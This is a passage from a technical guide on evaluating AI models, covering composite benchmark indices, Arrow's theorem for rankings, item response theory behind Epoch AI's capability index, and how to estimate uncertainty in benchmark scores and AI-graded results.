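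Opposing strengths often cancel out in an index like this. Opus 5.5 is 4 points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, and because the weights are equal, the two results together add nothing to the overall gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, but is 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the index. Someone who needs a model for command-line work would do better to look at the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores than at the index.

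Replacing tasks in an index can change how models compare more than most new models do. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap is 12 points, and it is widest on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, both new to the index. The larger gap mostly reflects a change in what the index measures, and is not evidence that open-weight models fell 9 points further behind in a few weeks.

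Giving each category 25% is a judgment about what matters. For its indices of particular fields, the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis, instead weights each ability by how often real tasks in the field require it. Its finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to business knowledge, 30% to carrying out long assignments with tools and 20% to reasoning. Weights like these are easier to defend for a buyer in that field because they bring the composite closer to an estimate of how much of the field's work a model could do.

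### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Average ranks avoid the problem of comparing points across tasks, but they share a fault with min-max scaling and z-scores, since adding a model can change the order of two others. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can avoid every fault of this kind. The theorem was about elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it with models as the candidates and tasks as the voters. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

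1. No single task settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the others.
2. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
3. The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, so adding a third model can't change it.
4. The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four of them rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X and Y each win 10 of their 18 pairwise contests, so they tie for first place. Then they add a fourth model, W, which loses to Y on all nine tasks but beats X on three. Y now has 19 wins and X has 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that doesn't affect the order), so Y alone is first. Counting wins therefore breaks the third condition, because the order of X and Y on each task hasn't changed.

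Settling each pair by majority vote meets the third condition, because W's scores don't affect the comparison between X and Y. But on the original nine tasks, X beats Y by six to three, Y beats Z by seven to two, and Z beats X by five to four. These majorities form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking, and the fourth condition fails.

The theorem doesn't cover the arithmetic mean of raw scores, which uses the sizes of the gaps between scores and not just their order. A's and C's averages stay the same whatever B scores. But the evaluator has to accept that a point is worth the same on every task. Zhang and Hardt object that one task with widely spread scores can then dominate the ranking, and that using the average favors progress on tasks where progress is easy. Normalizing by the spread of the scores would address the first objection, but the result would again depend on which models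 are in the pool.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable the benchmark suites of the time were. They scored each suite's diversity from 0, when all its tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings have nothing in common. For seven suites that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between the models' scores on a task without changing the models' order. They used an algorithm to search for the mixture of replacements that changed the overall ranking most. The more diverse suites were much less stable. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that switched places and 0.77 with the largest move by any one model.

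The Open LLM Leaderboard, with 100 models and six tasks, had a diversity of 0.82. In the worst case that the algorithm found, 54% of its model pairs switched places and one model moved 86% of the way across the ranking. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that rank models in mostly the same order, had a diversity of 0.13, and only 12% of its pairs switched.

These are extreme worst cases, because the search could leave a task with as little as 1% of its correct answers, which nearly removes it from the average. Shrinking the gaps on a task has the same effect as lowering its weight, so the experiment mainly shows that weights matter more when tasks disagree. This has to be true to some extent, since no set of weights can reorder models that every task ranks the same way. When each task had to keep at least half of its answers, the share of switched pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard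 fell to 13%, though one model still moved 45% of the way across the ranking.

For 11 suites that rank models by pairwise wins, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones to disturb their order. The correlations with diversity were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50. In more than half of the suites, some model moved at least half of the way across the ranking. In seven of the 11 suites, however, that could be a move of only two places, because each covered only 26 models and the top fifth was about five.

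*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) rejects the fourth condition. It argues that a rule for benchmarks doesn't have to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, because real results follow patterns. The paper identifies three patterns under which majority voting across tests produces a proper ranking, and adding new models doesn't change the order of the existing ones. The easiest to picture is *single-peakedness*, which requires that the models can be lined up so that each test ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With models lined up from smallest to largest, for example, a speed test might rank the smallest highest, an accuracy test the largest, and a test of value for money one somewhere in the middle.

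Gordienko and colleagues treated measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length, rather than tasks, as the voters. They used published results for 23 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They looked for sets of three measures whose majority preferences formed a cycle, such as most measures ranking model A above B, B above C, and C above A, and found them in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two others when models were ordered by average rank. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

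The pattern is fairly common. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Neither the 51 nor the 41% is a good guide to how often tasks conflict. More accurate models tend to be slower, but a model that does well on one task usually does well on others, so cycles between tasks are probably rarer.

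An evaluator can quickly check any table of scores for single-peakedness. In a single-peaked set of rankings, every group of three models includes at least one that never comes last among the three on any task. X, Y and Z fail this check because each of them comes last on some task. If A's score on T4 were 12, the invented models would pass on the three tasks that all of them took, because A would come last on every one. No new model could then change the order B, C, A that majority voting gave them earlier. C's 2-point lead over A on T2 would still count the same in the vote as a 40-point lead.

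## Placing models that took different tests on one scale

Averaging scores from different tasks can put the worse AI model ahead, and a vote between models ignores the size of each lead. A latent capability model avoids both problems because it uses every score in an incomplete table and the size of the gaps between them. But it has to assume that each AI model has a single level of capability and each task a single level of difficulty.

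### From school exams to AI benchmarks

Exam boards had this problem long before AI evaluators did. A mark of 60% on a hard paper may be a better result than 80% on an easy one, so a board can't rank students who sat different papers by their marks alone. Item response theory (IRT), which grew out of educational testing, estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

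chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above, and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. If some students sit both papers, or the papers share some questions, the overlap shows how much harder one paper is, so all the students can go on one scale.

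A common extension multiplies the difference by a slope. The steeper a question's slope, the more sharply it separates students just above its difficulty from those just below it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) gives the information a question provides about a student as slope² × p(1 − p), where p is the student's chance of answering correctly. For a given slope, this is greatest when p is 50%. When p is 99%, the question provides only about 4% as much.

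School testing applies these formulas to single questions. Ho and colleagues applied the same curve to whole benchmark scores, because item-level results aren't available for many benchmarks. This let them include far more tests, but it makes the result depend on how items are grouped into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its items count about twice as much.

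### The invented data on one scale

If all slopes equal 1, the formula can be rearranged into

ln(p / (1 − p)) = capability − difficulty.

The left side is the *log-odds* of the score. A's 90 on T1 has log-odds of 2.20, and C's 85 has 1.73. The ten scores in the invented table give ten such equations. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the equations unchanged, so we fix one value by setting C's capability to 0. Least squares then finds the capabilities and difficulties that minimize the total squared difference between the two sides of the equations.

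| Model | Capability | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | T1 | −1.91 |
| B | 0.27 | T2 | −0.84 |
| C | 0 | T3 | 0.43 |
| | | T4 | 1.69 |

B now leads A, although A's average was 20 points higher. The estimates also imply scores for the empty cells, about 17 for A on T4 and 90 for B on T1. With those filled in, A averages 54 and B averages 57.

B's lead of 0.16 is a weighted average of three comparisons. B leads by 0.25 on T2 and by 0.20 on T3, each with a weight of 0.4. The third comparison is indirect and has a weight of only 0.2. A beat C by 0.46 on T1, and B beat C by 0.35 on T4, which puts A ahead of B by 0.11.

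Without T2 and T3, only the indirect comparison would be available, and it would rank A first on very weak evidence. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a score's log-odds is 1/√(np(1−p)), so with 100 items per task the indirect estimate of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.57. With all ten scores, the standard error of B's lead is about 0.21, which is still larger than the lead, so the order remains uncertain.

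If C were also missing, nothing would connect A and B. Adding 5 to both B's capability and T4's difficulty would then not change any predicted score.

Anthropic's internal version of the ECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*, the two sets of results are only sparsely connected, so scores on the internal index aren't directly comparable with scores on the public one.

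### How Epoch AI fits its index

The ECI uses the logistic curve with a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

The capability in this formula is the model's ECI. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
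| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The benchmarks differ in influence even though nobody chooses weights for them. The information a score provides grows with the square of its benchmark's slope, so a score near 50% on ARC-AGI would count nearly seven times as much as a score near 50% on WeirdML if the two benchmarks were equally noisy.

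Actual scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. The standard deviation of a score is

2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score)).

With a noise level of 0.10, for example, scores are typically about 10 points above or below the curve where the expected score is 50%, and about 6 points where it is 90%. Sampling alone would cause this much scatter on a test with 25 right-or-wrong items. Most benchmarks are much larger, so noise at that level would have to come mainly from something else, such as models' specialties or differences in how testers ran the benchmark.

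The fit is Bayesian, so it needs starting assumptions, or *priors*. Every capability and difficulty from −50 to 50 on a provisional scale starts out equally plausible. The fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes and noise levels usually vary. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope closer to the typical one than its own results would suggest. The prior for typical noise is centered on 0.10. The fit does not use release dates, developers or computing power.

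Software then draws many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. A model's published ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

A model needs at least four normalized scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Scores outside that range provide little information about exactly how capable a model is, but the index still includes them for models that qualify.

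The provisional scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI stretches and shifts each draw until Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Suppose one draw puts those two at 1 and 3 on the provisional scale and a third model at 5, which gives the third model an ECI of 170. If another draw puts GPT-5 at 3.5 and leaves the other two where they were, the third model's ECI is 162, only because the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the provisional scale has changed.

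The two anchor models therefore have no uncertainty on this scale, but only because Epoch AI defined it that way. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the interval for GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, is about 2 points wide. The interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small 2023 model with an ECI of 54, is 39 points wide.

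### Why a score can change without new results

All the capabilities and difficulties are estimated together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns of slight shifts, but in a small table of results they can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

Suppose a fourth model, D, takes only T1 and T4 and scores 75 and 35. A's estimated capability rises from 0.11 to 0.23 and B's falls from 0.27 to 0.15, so A now leads. D did worse than A and C on T1 and better than B and C on T4, which suggests that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than they had seemed. A's 90 on T1 therefore indicates a higher capability than it did before, and B's 20 on T4 indicates a lower one.

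With min-max scaling and z-scores, adding a third model could also change the order of two others, but only because it changed the range or spread of the scores. Here D's results are evidence about how hard the tasks are, and using them is reasonable if D is an ordinary model. If D is a specialist in whatever T4 tests, its results make T4 look too easy and lower B's score unfairly. One model's results can't show whether it is a specialist, and a model that links many others is worth checking more closely.

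### How well the method has held up

The Rosetta Stone paper used an earlier, non-Bayesian version of the fit, which minimized squared errors in the scores. It set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Ho and colleagues first compared the fitted curves with the actual scores. The average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for) was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore explains most of the differences between models on benchmarks with many scores, but a sizable part remains unexplained.

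They also checked whether the estimates agreed with a different kind of measure, the *time horizon* calculated by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median R² of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough models in common. This is good evidence that the composite contains more information than a typical benchmark, although METR's tasks are about software and provide little evidence about other skills.

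The choice of benchmarks made only a moderate difference to the trend. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out a random subset of benchmarks each time. The median estimate of the best models' rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the data, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. They did not report how often pairs of models switched order, so the test supports the trend more than the ranking. Using a different benchmark to set the scale changed the results little. Including models with fewer benchmark results also gave similar estimates overall, but more models had implausibly high or low scores.

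Developers might train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates based on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates based on other benchmarks. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result is inconclusive.

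The estimates for very hard benchmarks are less reliable. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of difficulties would fit the scores equally well. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### One capability or several

A single capability scale implies that the more capable of two models has the higher expected score on every task, so the fit treats any exception as noise. For example, A beat C on T1 but lost to it on T2 and T3. The gaps were 2 to 5 points on 100 items, so this reversal could well be due to chance.

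Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models that do well in one area therefore usually do well in others.

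These correlations probably overstate how closely benchmarks agree on current rivals, because some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering only recent models may correlate less strongly. This year's leading models are harder for a buyer to compare, since their specialties matter more and general progress matters less.

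Anthropic's Claude models are a clear example of specialization. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations scored higher on software benchmarks than their general ECI predicts, and lower on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

That comparison uses a separate index for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in one field. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

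A general score can then depend on which benchmarks a model took. If that model's only results were in mathematics, its general ECI would be closer to 160, and it would rank above an all-rounder at 157 that is better overall. An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing the mix of fields behind each model's results.

Epoch AI scales all the field indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. They still show when a model or a family of models pulls ahead in one field. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for the cybersecurity index Epoch AI added 34 and refitted everything together.

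A multidimensional latent capability model goes further by estimating several abilities for each AI model and how much each task depends on each ability. The chance of success on an item becomes

logistic(slope × (k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − difficulty)),

where each θ is one of the model's abilities and each k is the weight that the item gives it. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, at a rate that differs between items.

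The extra abilities improve predictions when there is enough data. Krumdick and colleagues tested each of 65 models on all 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They then used a small number of a model's answers to predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not yet taken. A multidimensional version predicted scores more accurately than the one-dimensional one, with an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 well-chosen items. It still had one general ability that affected every item, so the result supports adding to the single scale more than abandoning it. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which now dominate the top of most rankings.

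Public score tables are missing far more scores. A four-axis extension of the ECI separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done with tools, and older question-answering tests. It also includes human test-takers. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on expert science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single axis can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

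The extension predicts left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional fit, but only 6% of its table is filled. Repeated runs using only the scores produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only when the fit also included the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. With data this sparse, a ranking on one axis can depend as much on those assumptions as on the test results.

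### Whether equal gaps mean equal improvements

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals as the Celsius scale does. In the ECI, the logistic curve determines the intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Those values come from the shape of the curve, not from any measurement showing that the second improvement is twice as large.

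Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fit about as well as the S-shaped curve. Its R² was 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. On the straight line, the second improvement is only about 1.7 times the first.

In the invented data, the choice of curve changes the relative sizes of the gaps between models but not their order, which is B, A, C. With the logistic curve, B's lead over A (0.16) is about 1.5 times A's lead over C (0.11). With a straight line through the raw percentages, B leads A by 4.0 points and A leads C by 0.4, so the first gap is more than nine times the second.

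Even the order of the models is reliable only where the gaps are clear. The Rosetta Stone paper fits the logistic curve by minimizing errors in the percentages rather than in the log-odds. With that method, B stays first at about 0.20, but A falls to −0.02, just behind C. Log-odds stretch differences near the ends of the percentage scale, so A's 90 on the easy task counts for more in the log-odds fit.

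The essay treats the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem in itself. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank hardly changes the overall picture, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. The essay sees a larger problem in how evaluators design new benchmarks, which is to separate current models. If new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of difficulty, models' scores on them would rise quickly even if underlying progress was slowing. The slopes are supposed to correct for this, but they can do so reliably only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data support ranking models by capability but not measuring the distances between them.

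Equal intervals matter most for claims about acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, and METR's time horizons also seemed to grow faster from about then. The essay suggests that both changes could come from the way the tests were built. The detection method also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Anthropic's check for a steeper ECI trend also depends on equal intervals, because a ratio of two slopes means little if a unit late in the series is larger or smaller than one at the start.

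Choosing between two models requires much less, because if higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, any curve that always rises will keep clearly separated models in the same order. A buyer who wants to know how much better one model is can convert the gap into expected scores on a relevant task. For instance, going from an ECI of 145 to 150 raises the expected score by 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML.

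## Measuring the uncertainty of a score on one task

Errors in task scores carry over into the composite score. A model's score on one task can be too high or too low because the test items were unusually easy or hard for it, because its performance varies between runs, or because the grader marked some answers wrongly. Rerunning the test reduces only some of these errors.

| Source of error | Do more runs reduce it? | Do more items reduce it? |
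|---|---|---|
| Which items the test contains | No | Yes |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| A grader that marks the same answer differently each time | Yes, if it grades every run afresh | Yes |
| A grader that is consistently too lenient or too strict | No | No |

### Items and runs

The formula √(p(1−p)/n) works only for items marked right or wrong. For tasks that give partial credit, Miller uses the general standard error of a mean,

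SE = √(Var(s) / n), where Var(s) = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1).

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of items. Using the formula for right-or-wrong items on partial-credit scores usually makes the error bars too wide, because partial-credit scores tend to vary less than zeros and ones with the same average.

Miller then splits the variance in two. Each item has an expected score x, the average the model would get by answering it again and again, and single answers scatter around that average with variance σ². If the model answers every item K times and the evaluator averages the results for each item,

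SE² = (Var(x) + average σ² / K) / n.

Var(x) is the between-item variance, which comes from some items being harder for the model than others. The average σ² is the within-item variance, which comes from randomness in the answers. Only the within-item part shrinks as K grows.

Suppose A always solves 50 of the 100 items in T2, solves each of another 40 half the time, and never solves the last 10. Its expected score is 70%, the between-item variance is 0.11, and the within-item variance is 0.10.

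| Runs per item | Standard error for all items like these | Standard error for these 100 items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 0 |

If the target quantity is accuracy on all items of this kind, the second five runs add almost no precision. An evaluator who can collect 500 answers would do much better with 500 different items, each used once, for a standard error of 2.0 points. Repeated runs make more sense when new items are expensive or when only these 100 items matter.

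When a model answers each of 100 items five times, the evaluator should average the answers to each item first and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. This gives the correct figure of 3.6 points, whereas treating the answers as 500 independent results gives 2.0. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data at random and recalculating the score, must also account for repeated answers. The job-search company Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends running each input several times and then resampling the inputs.

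Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to remove the run-to-run part of the variance. In his example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The variance of a single answer's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between items and 1/6 within them. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it now lies between items, so repeated runs no longer reduce the uncertainty. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

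Published error bars often cover only one source of variance. *MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 52 web-research questions, ran each question three times and used the standard deviation of the three run averages as the error bar. In the basic English version, Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.8% with an error bar of 0.8 points. This error bar measures how much the score varies between runs on the same 52 questions. If the model's scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of questions gives a standard error of about 20/√52, or 2.8 points. Three runs are also too few to estimate the variation between runs well. If run averages are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their true standard deviation extends from about half the published figure to six times it.

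### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that items are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, translating one question into several languages, or taking many programming problems from one project. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions about it, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five questions about different passages.

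Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. The term is positive when items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, and close to zero when they are unrelated.

Suppose the 100 items in T2 come from 20 passages with five questions each. A gets all five right on 10 passages and two of five right on the other 10, for a total of 70. The easiest way to do the calculation is to add up the five deviations from A's overall average of 0.7 for each passage, square each sum and add the squares.

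1. On a passage with five right answers, each answer is 0.3 above the average of 0.7, so the deviations sum to 1.5.
2. On a passage with two right answers, the sum is 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.5.
3. Each of the 20 sums has a square of 2.25, and together they make 45.
4. The clustered standard error is √45 / 100, or 6.7 points.

The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage widens the 95% interval from 61–79 to 57–83, which means the 100 questions carry about as much information as 47 independent ones. If A had got every question right on 14 passages and every question wrong on the other six, the test would have carried only as much information as 20 independent questions.

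The size of this effect varies greatly between tests. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62.

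The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups, because it uses the groups in the sample to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates. A small open model's scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%.

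Qiu's remedy is to borrow information from other results. For groups of equal size m, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between scores on two items from the same group. This multiplier is called the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from templates based on 15 other questions. With 10 problems per template, the ordinary interval then has to be √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, times as wide. Intervals widened in this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the tests with grouped problems. The method did worse when a model got 16 attempts per problem and needed only one success. Coverage then fell as low as 76%.

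Programming problems from the same project were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from 12 software projects, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Drawing 40 problems from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 problems drawn at random. An evaluator who runs only part of a benchmark to save money should therefore spread the items over as many sources as possible, and can use earlier systems' results to see how much this matters.

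### Small tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. This approximation can be poor when a test has few items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this experiment of 80,000 simulated tests five times.

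Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian credible interval came close to the stated percentage at every test size.

The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate value of the true accuracy would imply, rather than the one implied by the observed score. With z = 1.96 for 95%, it is

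(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The center of the 95% Wilson interval is the score the model would have if it had got about two more items right and two more wrong. The Bayesian interval treats every accuracy as equally plausible before seeing any answers, which has the same effect as adding one right answer and one wrong one. After r right answers and w wrong ones, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta(1 + r, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

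The three methods give very different results for a model that gets 19 of 20 items right.

| Method | 95% interval for 19 out of 20 | 95% interval for 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, Beta(20, 2) and Beta(21, 1) | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

With 19 successes out of 20, the normal approximation's interval includes impossible scores above 100%. More seriously, it excludes accuracies of 77% to 85%, which the other two methods include. An evaluator who needed evidence that a safeguard works at least 85% of the time could therefore wrongly accept this result as enough. For a perfect score, the interval has no width, which would mean that 20 successes prove the model never fails.

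The simulation is better evidence for the Wilson interval than for the Bayesian one. The Bayesian method assumed that all accuracies were equally likely, and the simulation drew them that way, so the method's average coverage had to be right. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, though this effect shrank as the number of items grew. Intervals that are somewhat too wide are usually safer than intervals that are too narrow.

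The choice of interval matters little for a middling score on a larger test. For A's 70 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 60 to 78 and the normal one is 61 to 79. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no minimum number of items for the normal approximation, because that number depends on the score and on how the items are related. The Wilson interval needs no more data and hardly more work, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single right-or-wrong task with independent items.

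Uncertainty is harder to measure on small tests with grouped items. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 2 to 60 groups of five questions, a range that includes the 20 passages in the T2 example. Clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow on the smaller tests. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups had the right coverage at all sizes. Such a model is called *hierarchical* because it estimates the overall accuracy and the differences between groups together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical models to evaluations with few items, grouped data and random outputs.

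### A current example with 92 items

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research. Each item is a pair of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs.

If the 92 pairs are independent, the standard error of the 60% score is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92), or 5.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so the result is only weak evidence that the model has any skill at the task. If some proposals appear in more than one pair, the interval should be wider.

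The model's shortfall against people is clearer. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. Even if that estimate's standard error is as large as the model's, the 17-point gap has an interval of about 3 to 31 points, assuming the two errors are independent.

The researchers who labeled the pairs discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the benchmark includes only labels they felt strongly about. Because experts have firm views on the 92 pairs, the interval provides little evidence about how well a model would do on comparisons they are less sure about, where a research manager may most want help.

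### Adding the uncertainty from an AI grader

TASTE can compare a model's choice with a stored answer. Longer answers need a grader, which is now often another AI model. MARCA, for example, uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether each answer meets each requirement on a checklist. If an evaluator treats the AI's marks as correct, the score's interval leaves out grading error. The evaluator can estimate that error by having people grade a random sample of the same answers.

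Let a be the AI's grade for an answer and h the human grade. The corrected score is

average a over all n answers + average (h − a) over the m answers that people checked.

If the human grades are right, its standard error is approximately

√(Var(h)/n + Var(h − a) × (1/m − 1/n)).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people had graded every answer. The second comes from people grading only some of the answers, and is zero when m equals n.

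Suppose an AI grader produced A's 70 on T2 and people recheck 50 of the 100 answers. They find four that the AI wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed. The average of h − a is (1 − 4)/50, or −6 points, so the corrected score is 64%. Var(h) is about 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230, and Var(h − a) is 5/50 − 0.06² = 0.096. The standard error is therefore

√(0.230/100 + 0.096 × (1/50 − 1/100)) = 5.7 points.

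This is wider than the 4.6 points for the uncorrected score, and the corrected score is also 6 points lower. If only 20 answers had been checked, with the same rate of mistakes, the standard error would be 7.8 points. The AI's grades are still useful, because the 50 human grades alone would give a standard error of 6.8 points.

The formula works only if the evaluator picks the checked answers at random. Rechecking only suspicious answers is a good way to find mistakes, but it makes them seem more common than they are. Each model also needs its own sample, since a grader may score some models' answers more generously than others. The human grades can be wrong too, and having two people grade some of the same answers shows how often they disagree.

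### Tasks with several legitimate answers

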